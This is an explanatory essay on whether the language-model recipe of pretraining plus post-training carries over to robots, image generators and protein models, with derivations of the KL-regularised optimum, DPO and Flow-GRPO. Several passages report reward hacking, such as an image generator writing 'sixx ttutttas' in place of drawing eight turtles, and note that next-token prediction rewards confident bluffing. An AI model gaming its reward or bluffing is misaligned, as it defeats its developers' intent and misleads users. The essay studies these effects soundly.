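# Whether the Language Model Training Recipe Works for Other Kinds of AI

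## The two-stage recipe and the argument that it carries over

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large and varied body of text. In post-training, developers change which outputs the model is likely to produce, so that its answers are more often correct and it behaves more as people want. The recipe is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, credits the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", the last two of which are part of post-training.

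Many developers of robots that handle household objects, self-driving cars, image and video generators, and models of proteins and cells have adopted some version of the same recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, already lists robot controllers and predictors of molecular structure alongside chatbots as general-purpose AI. Whether the recipe works as well for these other systems as it has for text depends on what each stage does.

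### Pretraining

The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris". At each position in a real text, the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position.

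The probability that a model assigns to a given piece of data is its likelihood. For a passage of text it is a product, with one factor per token:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Pretraining adjusts the weights to make this as high as possible over all the training text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books. The largest pretraining runs take weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers accept the expense partly because scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's error and its size, data or computing power, let them forecast how much a bigger run will reduce that error.

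The first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, as on a web page full of quiz items. A user can often get a base model to do a task by putting a few worked examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. In a 2024 explainer for lay readers, OpenAI described the base model as able to solve problems but hard to use and liable to produce inappropriate content. It has these problems because it has learned to predict web pages, which is a different task from helping the person who typed the question.

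### Post-training

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples of the wanted behaviour, typically a request followed by a good answer. The objective is still next-token prediction, but on better text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. Some of the vocabulary comes from games and robotics. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into what it does, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

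InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), set the pattern for chatbots. The team started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs in place of a person. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers. Researchers had first developed this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for simulated robots and Atari games, so one part of the recipe had already carried over from other kinds of AI to language models.

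Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to exploit its errors. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. When a task has a right answer, developers can largely avoid the problem by using a verifiable reward, a score from an objective check such as a proof checker or a software test.

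In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers used such checks to train a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked them, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average and disfavoured the rest. If a right answer earns one point and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the spread of the scores gives each right answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If none of the 16 is right, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

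Over 10,400 steps of this training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own reasoning, which nobody had taught it to do. Later models score much higher but are still trained this way. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that most of the computation used to train language models today goes into reinforcement learning.

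### Correctness and values

Developers use verifiable rewards to train for correctness, and rewards from human preferences to train mainly for values, meaning broadly what people want from a system and what they want it not to do. Supervised fine-tuning can train for either, depending on the examples.

They differ in where the standard comes from. A sum has one correct answer, but people disagree about whether a reply is tactful, too long, or too dangerous to give, so the standard depends on whom one asks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The two standards overlap, since people who compare answers also tend to prefer true ones. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things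 up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Even so, the two can change independently, as DeepSeek's records show. The model from the experiment above reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. When the team added a reward for keeping to one language, readability improved but performance got slightly worse. The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through several further rounds of training, the last of which raised its score on ArenaHard, a test of user preference, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, in part because earlier rounds had already trained it on mathematics. Skill at reasoning did not make the model safer either. On DeepSeek's own test questions, without an outside filter, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the older DeepSeek-V3.

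DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the final 400 of the last round's 1,700 steps, because it found that using it for longer led to reward hacking. The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, which compared pairs of answers in place of human raters.

### What "transfer" can mean

The claim that the recipe transfers to robots or proteins can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

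Carrying the recipe over can mean repeating it on new data, by pretraining a fresh model on robot movements or protein sequences and then post-training it. Vedder predicts that robotics will follow language models in this way, with pretraining on a great many demonstrations and then reinforcement learning in simulation, although robotics has no ready-made source of data comparable to the internet.

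Carrying the recipe over can also mean reusing a language model's weights. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. It takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements. A monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Physical AI* (2026), traces the approach to RT-2, whose developers trained a vision-language model on web data and robot recordings together, with the robot's actions written as strings of whole numbers. The robot could then pick up an object "that could be used as a hammer", an ability it had not learned from the robot recordings. The borrowed knowledge covers what things are and what words mean, but not how an unfamiliar arm moves or what contact feels like.

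A finished language model can also do the new job itself. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot, in which Astra selected the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for a classical control program. Each attempt cost about $5, and the team had to adjust for the model's slowness. Speed is a general difficulty. When Anthropic tested language models as direct controllers of simulated bodies, it paused the simulator between the model's decisions because many tests would otherwise have failed because of slowness alone.

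Astra also shows how the meanings can overlap. According to Vedder, its pretraining included first-person video of people and recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance. If so, its success with a robot arm partly reflects repeating the method on robot data in a model that also uses language, and is poor evidence that text alone teaches a machine to move.

### The argument in five premises

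The argument for transfer, meaning repeating the training method for other kinds of AI, can be divided into five parts. This division is a way to organize the evidence, not an established theory.

1. Data: a large, varied record of the wanted behaviour exists.
2. Objective: predicting that record well requires the wanted skill.
3. Coverage: the base model already produces good outputs often enough for post-training to find them, and training can steer it towards them.
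4. Feedback: someone or something can recognise good outputs cheaply and often.
5. Values: the model already represents what people care about, so training can point to it.

If the premises about data and objective hold, pretraining puts the skill into the model. Coverage makes the skill reachable, and feedback improves it beyond the level of the examples. The premise about values is separate, because a system could meet the other four premises and become very capable while its developers still had to spell out, case by case, everything they did not want it to do.

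Text meets all five unusually well, though none of them perfectly.

The form of the training data matters as well as the quantity. A written proof is the kind of thing a language model has to produce. A robot has to produce motor commands, and a video of someone folding a shirt leaves out the forces in the hands. Text is also plentiful enough for developers to be selective. Vedder gives the example of Common Crawl, a scrape of the web that shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes after researchers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and similar clutter, which still left a great deal of writing.

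The premise about the objective rests on the idea that much of human skill leaves traces in text, and a model that predicts these traces well enough has acquired some of the skill. For example, a model has to work out the angle to put a high probability on the correct token after "so the remaining angle measures". But only part of the prediction task rewards what people want. A model that does not know an answer lowers its expected error more by guessing confidently than by admitting ignorance, so the same objective also teaches bluffing, as Vedder points out.

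There is a subtler problem, which leads into coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained models on a reasoning task with graphs and found that average prediction error could go on falling while the models became less useful as a starting point for selecting good answers. Average error is the wrong thing to look at, they argue. What counts is whether the model gives enough probability to good responses, including rare ones. For a prompt x and a response y drawn from the data, they define

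Cov_N = P[ p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

This is the share of responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so lower is better. A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for the simplest form of selection, drawing N answers and keeping the best, to work. Reinforcement learning probably needs something similar, but there is less theory to support this.

The main result favours the recipe, because next-token prediction improves coverage as a by-product, and coverage can improve faster than average error does. However, the data must already contain good responses with some minimum probability, since predicting the data will not teach a model behaviour that nobody recorded. This condition is demanding outside text.

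DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for two of its smaller base models, with 7 and 16 billion weights. Gains appeared only from 32 billion upwards, and the company's researchers concluded that base models must be large. But in another of their experiments, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, while the version its makers had post-trained in the ordinary way scored 7.9%. Coverage explains both results better than size does, because a small model trained on a lot of mathematics may already produce an occasional right answer, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start from.

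Text answers can be scored by computer in very large numbers. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps, at 512 answers each, produced about 5.3 million scored attempts. No robot laboratory could observe that many attempts at a task. But even some text tasks lack such plentiful feedback, because the check is slow or vague. *DeepSeek-R1* reports little progress on software engineering because running the tests took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had no reliable check for good writing. For tasks of that kind, it fell back on supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

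The evidence on values is more indirect. People fill their writing with praise, blame, apology and advice, so a model that predicts it has to learn what people approve of. That would explain why a small amount of post-training has such a large effect. InstructGPT's post-training used 13,000 demonstration prompts and 33,000 ranked ones, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining data. Yet the model learned to follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, which were very rare in the fine-tuning data. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked its answers about as much as those who had. Post-training seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned in pretraining. It is less clear how much of people's values the model had learned, because following instructions is a modest part of what people care about, and InstructGPT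 did not significantly improve on GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

Three tasks show that the premises that hold outside language vary from task to task. Folding laundry puts the data premise in doubt because no collection of robot movements is comparable to the text on the internet. It also puts the feedback premise in doubt because each physical attempt takes time, wears out the machine, and requires somebody to lay the shirt out again.

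Chess, by contrast, has plentiful game records, and a program can easily determine the winner from the rules. But the data premise may not be needed at all, because a program can generate its own records by playing against itself.

The objective is the recipe's weak point in designing enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A model can learn to predict natural protein sequences, and databases hold huge numbers of them. But those sequences persisted because they helped some organism survive, while the designer may want an enzyme that digests plastic in a factory tank. The model may or may not need to learn what a protein does to predict its sequence. The values premise is doubtful here too, since a string of amino acids doesn't show whether anyone would want the molecule made.

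## What post-training does to a pretrained model, in text and in images

Post-training can build only on good outputs that the base model already produces occasionally. This coverage premise comes from a short mathematical argument about the best result post-training can reach. The same mathematics applies to any model that assigns probabilities to outputs, and engineers have used it on image generators as well as chatbots.

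### The best model that stays close to the base model

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model p gives to an output x, and let r(x) be the reward for that output. The aim of reinforcement learning is a new model q whose outputs have a high average reward.

Taken literally, that aim is a bad one, because the surest way to get a high average score is to produce only the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and point out that even a perfect reward would lead to it. A chatbot trained this way would answer every request for a birthday poem with the same poem. Milder forms are common, and researchers have seen reward training make models repetitive or less fluent in translation, summarisation and code generation.

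Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, one draws outputs from the new model and works out, for each, how many times more probable it is under the new model than under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

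KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log[ q(x) / p(x) ]

It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely produced. The full objective is then

J(q) = (average of r(x) under q) − β · KL(q‖p)

where β is a number that sets the price of moving away. With a large β the new model stays close to the old one, and with a small β the reward dominates.

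The best possible q has an exact formula, which takes four lines to derive. Both terms are averages over outputs drawn from q, so they fit into one sum:

J(q) = Σ q(x) · { r(x) − β · log[ q(x) / p(x) ] }

Since r(x) equals β · log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β · Σ q(x) · log{ q(x) / [ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ] }

The part in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z, fixes this and defines a new distribution:

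q*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Putting q* into the previous line gives

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖q*)

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at q = q*. The ideal post-trained model is therefore the base model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

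Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, the standard procedure for updating beliefs on evidence. The base model is the prior, or the belief before the evidence, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence about which outputs are good, and q* is the updated belief. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about the process, because training on reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, and other methods that aim at a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning.

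The formula describes a target, q*, that training may not reach in practice. A network may be unable to represent q* exactly, and training uses only a small sample of the possible outputs. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not explain some regularities, such as why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### A worked example, and the coverage condition

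Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.25. The multiplier is then exp(4), or about 54.6, for correct outputs and 1 for wrong ones.

If the base model is right 5% of the time, the correct outputs have a total weight of 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73 after the multiplication, and the wrong ones keep their weight of 0.95. The ideal post-trained model is right 2.73 / (2.73 + 0.95) of the time, which is about 74%. Raising accuracy further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The average reward minus the penalty is about 0.33 at 74%, but would be only 0.25 at 100%.

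If the base model is right one time in a million, the same arithmetic gives a much less useful result.

| Base model's success rate | Success rate at the optimum (β = 0.25) | Average number of attempts to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 74% | 20 |
| 0.1% | about 5% | 1,000 |
| one in a million | about 0.0055% | 1,000,000 |

In theory, a smaller β would help. At a β of about 0.07, the optimal success rate in the one-in-a-million case is 50%. But the developers do not already have q*. The training program has to try outputs to identify which ones earn the reward, and the first success takes about 1/p attempts, where p is now the base model's success rate.

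DeepSeek's method compares 16 answers to each question. If the model's success rate is 5%, about 56% of these groups contain at least one right answer. If it is one in a million, only one group in 62,500 does, and the rest provide no training signal. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that the problems that would extend a model's abilities are therefore the least able to provide a training signal. And if the base model gives an output a probability of exactly zero, multiplying that probability cannot raise it.

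The formula also implies that, with a right-or-wrong reward, the correct answers to a question keep their relative proportions, because each gets the same multiplier. If the base model uses algebra in two thirds of its correct solutions and geometry in the rest, so does the ideal post-trained model. The ideal model also has a higher success rate on every question that the base model could sometimes answer. Real training often departs from both predictions, and much of the dispute about reinforcement learning is about how large the departures are.

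The derivation holds whether the output x is a paragraph, a picture, a movement of a robot arm or a string of amino acids. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. Domains differ in how probable good outputs are under the base model, where the reward comes from, and whether anyone can compute p(x).

### Learning from preferences without a reward model

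Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x) = β · log[ q*(x) / p(x) ] + β · log Z

A post-trained model can serve as its own reward model, because an output's implied reward depends on how much more probable post-training has made it. But the reward also depends on Z, a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute for text.

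Comparisons get rid of it. A standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt and have the same Z, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log[ q(A) / p(A) ] − β · log[ q(B) / p(B) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if β is 0.25 and post-training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the formula predicts that people prefer A about 59% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts q to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible under this formula. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

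DPO replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT with ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons. In experiments with language models of up to 6 billion weights, it controlled the sentiment of text better than the usual reinforcement learning method, and matched or beat that method at summarisation and dialogue.

DPO is simple, but its set of comparisons is fixed, so the model makes no new attempts during training and cannot discover a better answer than those in the set. DPO also needs the likelihoods q(x) and p(x). These are easy to compute for any model that generates one token at a time, including chatbots and some protein models, but most image generators don't work that way.

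### Three ways to post-train an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Its developers train it by adding noise to real pictures and adjusting the network until it can predict the cleaner version.

The procedure makes the likelihood of a finished picture impractical to compute, because the same picture could emerge from an enormous number of noise patterns along different paths, and its probability is a sum over all of them. Pretraining instead optimises a bound, a quantity that is never greater than the logarithm of the likelihood but is much easier to compute. The same problem arises for robot policies that generate movements by diffusion. RECAP, a post-training method for robots, avoids it by working without likelihoods.

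In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) got around the problem with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats the removal of noise as a chain of decisions. At each step, the model takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and produces a slightly cleaner picture. The reward comes only at the end. Although the probability of the whole picture is unknown, the probability of each step is easy to calculate, because the sampler draws the next picture from a bell curve whose centre and width are known. Training can therefore raise the probability of every step that led to a well-scored picture and lower the probability of those that led to a badly scored one.

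The team applied DDPO to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available image generator, with 50 steps per picture and 256 pictures per training round. Some rewards were unrelated to taste, such as one for pictures that compress into a small file. Users cannot ask for this in a prompt because captions rarely mention file size. The model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth out what remained. Another reward came from a predictor of aesthetic quality trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score on its ten-point scale rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored pictures. A rival technique that steers each picture towards a higher score without retraining the model reached 6.14.

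Another experiment used prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A second AI model described each picture in words, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original model never succeeded with the dolphin, and training on that prompt alone would probably never have helped, since no attempt would have earned a useful reward. But the team trained the model on 45 animals and three activities together, and what it learned from easier combinations carried over to the dolphin. Related tasks can therefore provide coverage of a harder one, so the condition is less strict than the arithmetic for a single prompt implies.

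Nearly all the pictures from this experiment also became more like cartoons, although nobody had rewarded that. Black and colleagues suggest either that pictures of animals doing housework are more often cartoons than photographs in the pretraining data, or that cartoons are easier for the describing model to interpret. The first explanation is the one we would expect from the formula for q*. If most of the base model's successful pictures of a bear washing dishes are cartoons, rewarding success will produce more cartoons.

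*Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace et al., 2023) introduces Diffusion-DPO, which applies DPO to images by replacing the missing likelihood with a bound. The method starts with two pictures for the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. It adds noise to both and measures how accurately the model in training removes it, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The difference in accuracy stands in for log[q(x)/p(x)] in the DPO formula. Training increases the model's advantage over the frozen copy on the preferred picture relative to its advantage on the rejected one. The team trained SDXL on about 851,000 comparisons, and human evaluators preferred its images to the original model's. The bound makes the method approximate in a way that DPO for text is not. As with DPO for text, the model generates no new samples during training.

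Many recent image generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a direction of travel from noise to picture. The usual sampler follows this direction without adding randomness, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. This makes generation efficient for users but is a problem for reinforcement learning, which requires varied attempts and a probability for each step.

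*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restores randomness by adding a little noise at every step. It corrects the direction of travel to compensate, so that the overall distribution of pictures at each stage stays the same as before. The probability of each step then follows a bell curve, as in DDPO, and the KL penalty reduces to a simple formula based on the squared difference between the two models' directions. The rest is the group method that DeepSeek used for mathematics, with several pictures for each prompt instead of several answers. Too little noise makes the attempts so similar that learning is slow, and too much degrades the pictures so badly that none earns a reward.

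Generating pictures is slow, so Liu and colleagues trained on rough ones. They generated each picture in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. *OP-GRPO* (2026) extends the method to waste fewer pictures. It trains partly on pictures from earlier versions of the model and corrects for the mismatch between those versions and the current one.

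Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test in which a program checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the other models in the comparison, scored 84%. Stable Diffusion's accuracy at writing requested words inside a picture rose from 59% to 92%. Flow-GRPO also did much better than supervised fine-tuning and a version of DPO for flow models.

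The details fit the coverage condition well. Before this training, the model already placed objects correctly 24% of the time and drew the right number 50% of the time, so successes were easy to find. Afterwards the figures were 99% and 95%. Although the model had practised drawing two to four objects, its accuracy with five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%.

### Reward hacking in images

A program that counts objects in a picture does not check the picture's quality. Image generators trained on rewards from such programs can therefore score highly with pictures that nobody would want.

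When Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for drawing the right number of animals, it began to write labels instead of drawing the correct number, because their scoring model could read text. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". When they rewarded pictures that are hard to compress, the generator eventually produced pure noise. Their method, DDPO, has no KL penalty, and they dealt with the problem by choosing by hand the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

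*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers some support for this approach, observing that, for language models, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Liu and colleagues tested this on images and disagree. They trained with and without the penalty and measured quality on a separate set of prompts using DeQA, an automatic score. The original model scored 4.07.

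| Flow-GRPO training | Score on the trained task | Image quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Object placement, no KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 |
| Object placement, with KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 |
| Writing in images, no KL penalty | 93% | 3.66 |
| Writing in images, with KL penalty | 92% | 4.06 |

With the penalty, the model reached about the same task score and kept almost all of its quality, but training took longer. This is good evidence that the penalty does more than slow training down. But the quality measures are automatic, and a model could in principle learn to exploit those too.

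When the reward was instead a model of human preferences, measured quality held up without the penalty, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Korbak and colleagues' argument for text implies this outcome. A preference score can be a fair guide to which of two pictures people prefer and still be a poor objective to maximise without limit, because people also want variety. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

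### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

If post-training only reweights what the base model can already do, pretraining limits what post-training can achieve. This matters a great deal in domains where pretraining data is scarce. Researchers have debated this limit since 2025, mostly in work on language models trained with verifiable rewards.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in 128 attempts.

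Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

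Lucky guesses could have explained this, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was soundly reasoned. The base model also gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did extend those abilities.

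This result partly reflects a flaw in the training methods. At the optimum q*, the success rate rises on every problem within reach, so pass@k should rise at every k. If the base model overtakes the trained one at some k, training must have lowered the success rate on some problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model's range can shrink in one stage of training and expand in another. It proposes learning only from the below-average attempts, which makes mistakes less likely without favouring any one solution, and reports that this largely preserved the base model's diversity.

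Others objected that the training had been too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes training for more than 3,000 steps in five domains, while conventional runs last a few hundred steps in one domain. Every 200 to 500 steps, the developers replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current one. In the worked example, each replacement would allow another multiplication by 54.6. A success rate of one in a million could rise to 0.0055%, then 0.3%, then 14%, then 90%, provided that enough successes occurred during training.

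NVIDIA reports rising pass@k over thousands of training steps and strong results on tasks where the starting model had always failed. This is some evidence that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve. But the starting model was small, with 1.5 billion weights, and had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so its reasoning ability came partly from a much stronger model. Also, a model that has failed every attempt at a task may still have a small chance of succeeding.

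Work from 2026 settles part of the dispute by looking at tasks with several steps, where a modest sharpening of the model's skill at each step looks like a new ability on the whole task. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets five steps in a row right 0.3⁵ of the time, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model completes the whole task 0.7⁵ of the time, or about 17%.

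Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea in four algebraic systems presented as unfamiliar puzzles, so that the models could not recall answers from pretraining. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems that combined two to five. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards average performance across all problems, so gains on common problems can outweigh losses on rare ones.

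They count these results as new abilities, but whether that is right depends on the definition. They treat a problem as out of reach if the model never solves it in a large sample, such as 128 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 0.24% still has about a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning does seem able to make a practically impossible task routine, as long as the model can sometimes do each part. The dolphin on the bike fits this too, since the image generator had learned about dolphins and bikes separately.

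"Sharpening" is also ambiguous. It can mean making a model's likely answers even likelier, or making its correct answers likelier. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference matters. A small base model solved 10% of 120 AIME problems at the first attempt, and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. Making the base model's likely answers likelier, without any information about which were correct, gave no consistent gain on AIME.

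A different intervention recovered 90.5% of the improvement. The base model wrote the solution but used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices for the next token differed. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. In 256 attempts, the base model with the trained model's choices substituted solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. So better accuracy does not seem to require the loss of range that Yue and colleagues observed. Reinforcement learning had mostly changed a few decisions, and the base model could write the rest of the solution without it.

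Similar evidence comes from inside the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning improves behaviour by changing the distribution of outputs, not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

Changing a few of a model's decisions can still improve its results a lot. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering, and raised its success rate on AutomationBench from 14.8% to 27.5%. Before this training, the model often overlooked a requirement in coding tasks or ran checks that missed its mistake. After training on software engineering, it wrote its own test files more often. It had also judged close comparisons in charts by eye, and training on charts taught it to measure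 the marks with code. These changes look like better use of skills the model already had.

The best remedy so far for problems that a model never solves is to show it some solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result that reinforcement learning of this kind makes no progress if the base model never produces a right answer, though new behaviour may appear near the limit of what the model can do. Cai and colleagues looked for problems near that limit by giving each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem and picking out those it almost never solved or only just failed to solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the weaker model was trained on them by supervised fine-tuning before ordinary reinforcement learning. The team repeated the cycle three times.

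Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered the share of test problems solved in 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings. With the added solutions, a few dozen well-chosen examples, the share rose by 9.8 points over the original models. In a domain where no stronger model exists to write such examples, they have to come from people or recorded data.

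## Where training data comes from when the internet does not hold it

The language model training recipe requires a large, varied record of the wanted behaviour. People put text, pictures and video on the internet for their own reasons, and language model developers could simply collect it. Nobody had a similar reason to record robots' movements, so robot developers have to produce most of their data themselves.

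### What a robot's training example contains

Developers often make training examples for robots by teleoperation. As Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), a person moves a robot through a task, such as pouring water from a pitcher, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. The model receives the images and state at one moment and learns to predict what the robot did next. Researchers call this imitation learning.

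Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language-action model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. It receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. It outputs the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. Training raises the average over the recordings of

log π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_{t−T}, …, o_t, C)

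where π is the policy, each o is a recent observation, each a is a command that followed, and C is the instruction together with anything else in the prompt. This is the language model's objective with commands in place of tokens. Because π0.7 generates its commands by flow matching, it optimises a bound on this likelihood, much as diffusion image generators do.

Web text and video supply plenty of observations and instructions, but no motor commands for robots. Written advice to fold a shirt in thirds doesn't specify how far each joint should turn in the next fiftieth of a second. Video shows movement only as a flat image, and the movement is usually that of a human hand, while many robots have a gripper with two flat fingers.

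### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, quantified the shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which is about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 84,000 years to finish.

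The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which a large group of people and robots had made in a little under a year. At that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for robots as language models have.

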